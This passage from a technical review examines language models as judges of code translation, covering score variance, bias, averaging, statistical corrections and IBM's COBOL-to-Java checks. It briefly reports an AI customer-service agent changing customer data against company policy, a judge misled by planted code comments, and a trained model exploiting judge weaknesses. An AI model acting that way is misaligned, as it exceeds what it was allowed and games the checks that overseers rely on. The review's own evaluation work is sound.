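| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 58.6% | 65.8% | 50.4% |

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always stop a judge's scores from varying between runs. Moon and colleagues used that setting and still ran each commercial model three times because the answers varied slightly. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), which had four judges assess 517 attempts at programming tasks, also found that identical submissions could receive different scores at temperature zero.

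A score that stays the same across runs isn't necessarily more accurate. On the summary task, Haldar and Hockenmaier compared a single ordinary run, a majority vote of three runs and a run with no randomness. The figures show accuracy against human labels, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries.

| Judge | One run, on average | Majority of three | No randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
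| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen version | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The paper concludes that removing the randomness hurts accuracy, but the losses are only 0.2 to 0.7 points, about the size of the normal variation between runs. It is safer to say that removing the randomness doesn't help. The majority vote gained 1.2 to 2.5 points but took three times as much compute.

The expected score from the 1-to-5 prompt avoids most of this problem because it averages over every digit the judge might have drawn. But if the judge writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning can vary between runs, and the expected score will vary with it.

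### Stable judges that are wrong

A judge that gives the same score every time can still be a poor judge. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small models each grade 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards.

| | Llama 3 8B (2024) | Qwen2.5 7B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
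| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score above (+) the human score | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The human raters' scores correlated at 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among them can't explain the low correlations. Llama was the more consistent judge but performed worse. Subtracting 23 points from each of its scores wouldn't raise the correlation, because Llama also ranked many answers in the wrong order.

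Qwen2.5 7B belongs to the same family and size class as the judge in F2STrans. Tiwari's test used general questions, not code, so the 0.340 doesn't apply to code translation, but it shows that a repeatable score from such a model may mean little.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found the same pattern with a larger model. GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025, judged 2,160 conversations in which an AI agent handled customers' requests to airlines and shops. It repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of the conversations. Two people checked a sample of 120 conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed a customer's data against company policy, for example by cancelling a booking it should have left alone. The judge passed all 11, perhaps because the conversations ended politely.

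Bias can make a judge more consistent. In *Bias in the Loop*, Qwen2.5-Coder repeated its verdict on 58.6% of code-generation pairs without notes and on 86.1% when a note praised the first answer's tone. With the note, it almost always picked the praised answer, so its verdicts changed less often. A team that checked only for consistency would have preferred the biased prompt.

### When two judges disagree

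Different models can give the same code very different scores. *AI-as-a-Judge for software quality assessment* (Chou, 2026, *Software Quality Journal*) examined this for code quality. According to Im's summary, the judges agreed only moderately, with intraclass correlations of 0.457 to 0.565. The attitude specified in the prompt also had a large effect on their scores. Chou concluded that the judges aren't interchangeable.

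*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* comes to the same conclusion. It recommends DeepSeek for ranking and sorting, and Claude where a score mustn't change after an edit that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. A translation judge needs this stability if its score is supposed to measure behaviour.

A project that changes its judge halfway through can't compare the old scores with the new ones. If the average translation score rises from 3.9 to 4.2 after a switch, the translations may be better, or the new judge may give higher scores for the same fidelity.

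### What averaging removes

Averaging several runs reduces the random part of the score. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, graded 20 plans for an asteroid-mining mission five times each against a checklist of 26 points. The absolute-agreement intraclass correlation was 0.748 for a single run and 0.937 for the average of five.

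The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this gain. If one run has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ runs has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}, \qquad r_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.748}{1 + 4 \times 0.748} = \frac{3.740}{3.992} = 0.937.$$

A reliability of 0.748 means that 74.8% of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between the plans and 25.2% from random error. Averaging five independent runs divides the error variance by five, from 25.2 to 5.04, while the stable part stays at 74.8. The new reliability is 74.8 / (74.8 + 5.04), which is 0.937 again.

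Most of the gain comes from the first few extra runs:

| Runs averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.748 | 0.856 | 0.899 | 0.937 | 0.967 |

These figures apply to one judge and one task. With only 20 plans, the single-run reliability could plausibly be from 0.59 to 0.87, which would put the five-run figure between 0.88 and 0.97. A translation team would have to measure its own judge's single-run reliability before using the formula. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, so it gives no gain for a judge that repeats the same answer.

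Averaging leaves bias untouched because every run contains the same bias. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random error, the average squared distance between the mean of $k$ runs and the deserved score is

$$b_i^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as $k$ grows. Suppose a misleading comment raises a translation's score by 0.8 and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.6. The typical error (the square root of the formula) is 1.0 with one run and 0.84 with five, and it stays above 0.8 however many runs are used.

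The reliability figure doesn't reveal this bias. If comments consistently raise the scores of some translations and not others, the formula counts that effect as a stable difference between translations. A judge with strong biases and little randomness can therefore have a reliability near 1.

del Campo and colleagues' own data show how large the remaining bias can be. In a separate test, four models graded the same ten plans written by GPT-5. These were their average scores out of 26:

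| Judge | Average score for GPT-5's plans |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.88 |
| o3 | 13.06 |
| GPT-5 | 10.75 |

The judges' highest and lowest average scores differ by nine points, and GPT-5 scored its own plans lower than any other judge did. Running Gemini 3 Pro a hundred times would give a very precise estimate of its average score, but that average would still be about nine points above GPT-5's.

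Averaging scores across different models can help more, since one judge's high scores may offset another's low ones, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. In Moon and colleagues' study, the "correct code" comment made all six judges more lenient in all five languages, so a panel of those six would have been more lenient too.

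## How can a judge be checked, its errors corrected and its scores put to use?

To detect a bias that every run and every judge shares, a team needs outside evidence about the translations, such as experts' grades, test results or sets of translations with a known order of quality. IBM used experts and ordered sets to check its COBOL-to-Java judges.

The experts graded a sample of translations and explained their grades. Froimovich and colleagues compared these with the judge's scores and explanations, then revised the prompt to bring the judge's output closer to the experts'. The judge's explanations also showed where it had reported errors that didn't exist, so the prompt includes instructions to ignore COBOL's EXIT statement, which needs no Java counterpart, and any "TODO" comments in the Java.

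A prompt tuned this way may fit the graded examples better than it fits new ones. The team tried to limit this, but the paper gives no figure for how closely the final judge matched the experts. A simple safeguard is to keep some grades out of the tuning and use them only for a final comparison.

### Three translations in a known order

Expert grading is too slow to repeat for every candidate judge, so IBM also builds test sets automatically. Each item has one COBOL source and three Java translations of decreasing quality, which a good judge should score in that order. *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* calls the method REFINE. It built the translation set in three steps:

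1. Three Llama 3 models, with 70, 3 and 1 billion parameters, translated 241 COBOL snippets from IBM's internal tests. The team expected the larger models to translate better.
2. Llama 3 405B graded each result from 0 to 100 in both directions, first as a translation of the COBOL into Java and then as if the COBOL were a translation of the Java. The team averaged the two grades.
3. The team dropped any set in which a smaller model's average was higher than a larger one's. This removed 67 sets and left 174.

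Each candidate judge then scored the translations from 1 to 7. A set of three translations contains three pairs. The alignment score is the share of pairs in which the better translation got the higher score, averaged over all the sets. A judge that gives the best translation a 6 and the other two a 4 orders two of the three pairs correctly and gets 0.67. Ties count as errors, so a judge that always gives a 5 gets zero. A judge that picked scores at random would get about 0.43.

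The team tested six models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families with two prompts each. One prompt described all seven levels and required a justification. The other asked only for a correctness score from 1 to 7. The smallest judge, Llama 3.2 3B, failed the test, and DeepSeek-Coder 33B did unexpectedly poorly for a code model. Several of the others performed too similarly to rank. The paper reports that REFINE helped IBM raise alignment from below 0.7 to above 0.9 on some coding tasks.

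The errors in these sets are ones that language models really make, which is an advantage over planted bugs. But Llama 3 405B, which was used to filter the sets, was also one of the six candidate judges. The filter kept a set only if that model's judgements matched the expected order, so the test favours it and any judge that tends to agree with it. The filter also removed 28% of the sets, probably including many of the hardest to rank. It kept sets with tied grades, so a judge could lose credit for correctly giving two equally good translations the same score.

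Telling a 70-billion-parameter model's work from a 1-billion-parameter model's is also fairly easy. REFINE is meant to run in rounds, with smaller differences each time. When the team did this for summaries of COBOL programs, the three best judges from the first round did worse. The paper reports only one round for translation. A harder set could include the dial function from earlier, with the corrected C version ranked first, the copied `n % 10` second and a version that always returns 0 third.

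### Good rankings with the wrong pass mark

A judge could get a perfect alignment score and still give every unusable translation a 4 or more, because alignment depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't show which of them mean "acceptable".

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared ratings from 33 model-judge set-ups with workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from the workers' own occupations. On the study's nine-point scale, a 7 or more meant that the response was usable without edits. The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses by that standard, while the judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%, depending on the set-up.

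Claude Opus 4.7 ordered 59.5% of response pairs correctly and a judge fine-tuned on such ratings ordered 59.6% correctly, but Opus accepted 3% of the responses and the fine-tuned judge about 90%. A judge can also come close to the workers' average score without matching their acceptance rate. GPT-OSS-120B came within 0.12 points of that average but accepted 78.4% of the responses, because many of its scores fell close to the cut-off.

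Lyu and Thompson also chose judges on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. The judge chosen for ordering pairs best misjudged the acceptance rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for one chosen for estimating that rate accurately. The study didn't cover code, and each response had only one worker's rating, so it can't show whether the judge or the worker was right about a particular response. But on any scale with a pass mark, a judge can order pairs well and still misjudge the acceptance rate.

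### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose a team accepts every translation that scores 4 or more, and the judge gives 80% of them such a score. To estimate how many are really acceptable, the team needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of acceptable translations it accepts) and its specificity (the share of unacceptable ones it rejects). If $\theta$ is the true share of acceptable translations and $p$ the share that the judge accepts, then

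$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\theta).$$

The first term counts correct passes and the second false passes. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the true rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or 77%. For 1,000 translations, the numbers work out like this:

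| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 731 | 38 | 769 |
| Not acceptable | 69 | 162 | 231 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

With these error rates, the raw rate is too high when fewer than 86% of the translations are acceptable and too low when more are. It also understates improvements. If the true rate rose from 77% to 95%, the raw rate would rise only from 80% to 92%.

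The estimate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 0.60 instead of 0.70, the estimated true rate would be 73%. Measuring specificity requires wrong translations, and a good translator produces few. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a system in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would halve the measured detection rate.

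A team could plant bugs to get more wrong translations, but judges may spot planted bugs more easily than real ones. The models in Mahmud's hardware study missed real bugs about three times as often as artificial ones. A safer method is to check extra translations that look suspicious, for example because they got low scores, and then weight the results to restore the original mix.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction also works for all five scores, but a team using it then has to measure how often the judge gives each score to translations of each true grade. On a five-point scale that means estimating 20 rates, so the team may have to merge rare grades first.

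### Is the judge worth using?

If experts have to label a sample anyway, their labels alone could provide an estimate of the true rate. Suppose they label 200 randomly chosen translations out of the 1,000. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for three methods, calculated from published formulas with the error rates above.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 77% | ±7.5 points |
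| The 200 human labels alone | 77% | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 77% | ±4.6 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction can do worse than using the labels alone, because it uses them only to measure the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues calculate that for the correction to do better, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%, even with unlimited translations to score. If the translator gets 95% of programs right and the judge has 95% on both measures, the correction would still do slightly worse than the labels alone.

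Prediction-powered inference uses the labels directly and adjusts them with the judge's scores:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human average on the sample} + \lambda \times (\text{judge's average on everything} - \text{judge's average on the sample}).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is near 1 for an accurate judge and near 0 for a useless one. The method also works on average scores. Suppose the experts average 3.7 on the sample, while the judge averages 4.1 on the sample and 4.2 on all the translations. Going by the judge's scores, the sample was slightly harder than the rest, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimated expert average for all the translations is $3.7 + (4.2 - 4.1) = 3.8$.

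*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for whether this is worth the trouble. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones should be at least 0.4, at which point adding the judge's scores makes each human label worth about one and a half labels. Below 0.2, the judge is too poor to use. The judge in the table has a squared correlation of 0.47. The best judge in Wang and colleagues' translation study had a correlation of 0.81 with human scores, or 0.66 squared, so it would be well above the 0.4 threshold if it did as well on a team's own code. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels, which is a bare minimum.

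### When the correction makes things worse

Both methods rely on a labelled sample that resembles the translations the team wants to assess. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of those translations. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the share of acceptable translations changes, so a team could reuse old labels after improving its translator. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity must stay the same, and a different translator or language pair could change them.

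In an invented example, the judge overlooks many bugs in the work of translator A, which copies the source closely, and wrongly rejects some correct work by translator B, which restructures the code. The team has measured the judge's sensitivity as 0.95 and its specificity as 0.70 on other translations.

| | Translator A | Translator B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable | 75% | 78% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
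| Judge's specificity | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Judge accepts | 81% | 75% |
| Corrected with the shared error rates | 79% | 69% |
| Corrected with each translator's own error rates | 75% | 78% |

B is better, but the judge prefers A, and the shared correction widens A's lead from about 7 points to 10.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

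Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each system. A low value means that the judge barely distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones, and a large difference between systems means that the systems can't share a correction. For code translation, the labelled sample should therefore cover every translator and language pair in the comparison. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reported that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, but Fiedler found that the paper hadn't examined error rates shared between systems.

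### Finding the wrong translations

A corrected rate implies that about 69 of the 800 accepted translations are wrong, but it doesn't identify them. IBM therefore runs several narrower checks alongside its judge. Froimovich and colleagues give two reasons for combining them. Model judges make more mistakes than experts and often know little about IBM's specialised software, such as CICS, which handles transactions on mainframes. The other checks are almost always right about what they cover, but they cover only part of the translation:

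- **Syntax:** The Java must parse and contain at least one statement that does something. The output can't be empty or repeat itself endlessly.
- **Variables and calls:** If the COBOL reads or changes a variable, the Java must do so too, and it must call the matching procedures. The check doesn't compare how many times this happens, because correct translations often differ there.
- **Database and transaction calls:** An algorithm designed for comparing biological sequences lines up these calls in the two programs. It finds calls that are missing, invented or have the wrong settings.
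- **Compilation:** The system inserts one translated method into an otherwise empty class and compiles it.

IBM's customer-record example shows why the combination helps. The judge alone detected an exception of the wrong type, but it missed an undeclared variable and described the call that aborts the transaction as correct when one of its settings was wrong. The narrower checks detected both of those errors. The judge also reported a problem that didn't exist. An error flagged by a precise check should therefore count for more than the judge's approval.

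When the paper appeared in July 2025, running the translated programs had been the least useful check for the effort it took, because the translator couldn't yet produce whole programs without errors. But some bugs are hard to find without running the program. The copied `n % 10`, for example, would pass checks like the four above.

### How much error can each use tolerate?

The same judge can be good enough for one job and dangerous in another.

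| Use | What the judge must get right | Most harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training pairs | the rough order of the candidates | consistently preferring bad pairs that later tests don't catch |
| Training signal | which outputs are better on the whole | a weakness that the model can learn to exploit |
| Tracking a product | the change between versions | a change in the judge, or in how it treats the new version |
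| Ranking systems | the difference between systems | more leniency towards one of them |
| Approving code | each individual translation | a false pass |

Judge errors matter least when the scores are used to choose training pairs, especially if tests follow, as in F2STrans. A training signal can also be useful despite a fair amount of error. *Latent Reasoning Guidance for Parallel Code Translation* trained a model to choose among Llama 3.3 70B's alternative lines of reasoning before Llama wrote any code, using a mixed reward in which GPT-5-mini's score played a small part. This guidance raised the share of working translations from 32.9% to 42.1%, whereas choosing at random lowered it to 27.3%.

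The study left the judge out of the final evaluation. Otherwise, a system that had only learned to get high scores from the judge could have seemed better. According to Jarmak, the warning sign of this problem is a score that keeps rising after independently measured quality has peaked.

IBM tracks its product by running the same tests on every version, so a judge that always scores half a point too high still shows the right change between versions. The precise checks can reveal other problems. When the team compared two translation models, one handled database and transaction calls better but received a lower score from the judge on one of the two benchmarks. Froimovich and colleagues suggest investigating such conflicts by reading individual translations.

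The team also breaks the judge's scores down by COBOL statement. Programs containing ADD averaged 5.04 out of 7, and those containing CALL averaged 2. But the paper's example coverage report lists nearly a hundred cases of ADD and only one of CALL, so the CALL average may be the score of a single translation.

Ranking two systems is riskier because a judge may prefer the style of one of them. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems and ran ordinary significance tests on the judges' raw scores. The tests often found differences that didn't exist. For scores on a short scale, the risk of this error was highest when agreement between the judge and the human raters was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. This may be because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks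 like a real difference.

Approving code for release leaves the least room for error. In the 1,000-translation example, nearly 9% of the accepted translations are wrong, and correcting the average doesn't fix any of them. IBM uses its judges for a different decision, to help determine whether a new version of a model is ready for release. In the translation product, developers review and approve each Java method, and the system generates unit tests to compare the method's behaviour with that of the COBOL.

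### What to report

A report of judge scores should give readers enough detail to repeat the measurement and work out how wrong it might be. Fiedler's checklist asks whether the results are raw or corrected, which labels the correction used, and what the confidence intervals cover. For the 1,000 translations above, a full report might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | exact model version and the dates of the runs |
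| Prompt | full text, including the rubric and any test results shown to the judge |
| Decoding settings | temperature 0, one run, printed score, no reasoning before the score |
| Score distribution | number of translations at each score from 1 to 5, and number of unusable answers |
| Pass mark | 4 or more, chosen on a separate set of translations |
| Labelled sample | 200 of the 1,000 chosen at random, all COBOL to Java from one translator, with a description of how experts and tests decided what was acceptable |
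| Sensitivity | 146 of 154, or 95% (95% confidence interval 90% to 97%) |
| Specificity | 32 of 46, or 70% (95% confidence interval 55% to 81%) |
| Result | judge accepted 80%; estimated true rate 77%, ±4.6 points, by prediction-powered inference |

Even with 200 labels, the interval for specificity is so wide that this judge might be accepting anywhere from a fifth to nearly half of the wrong translations.
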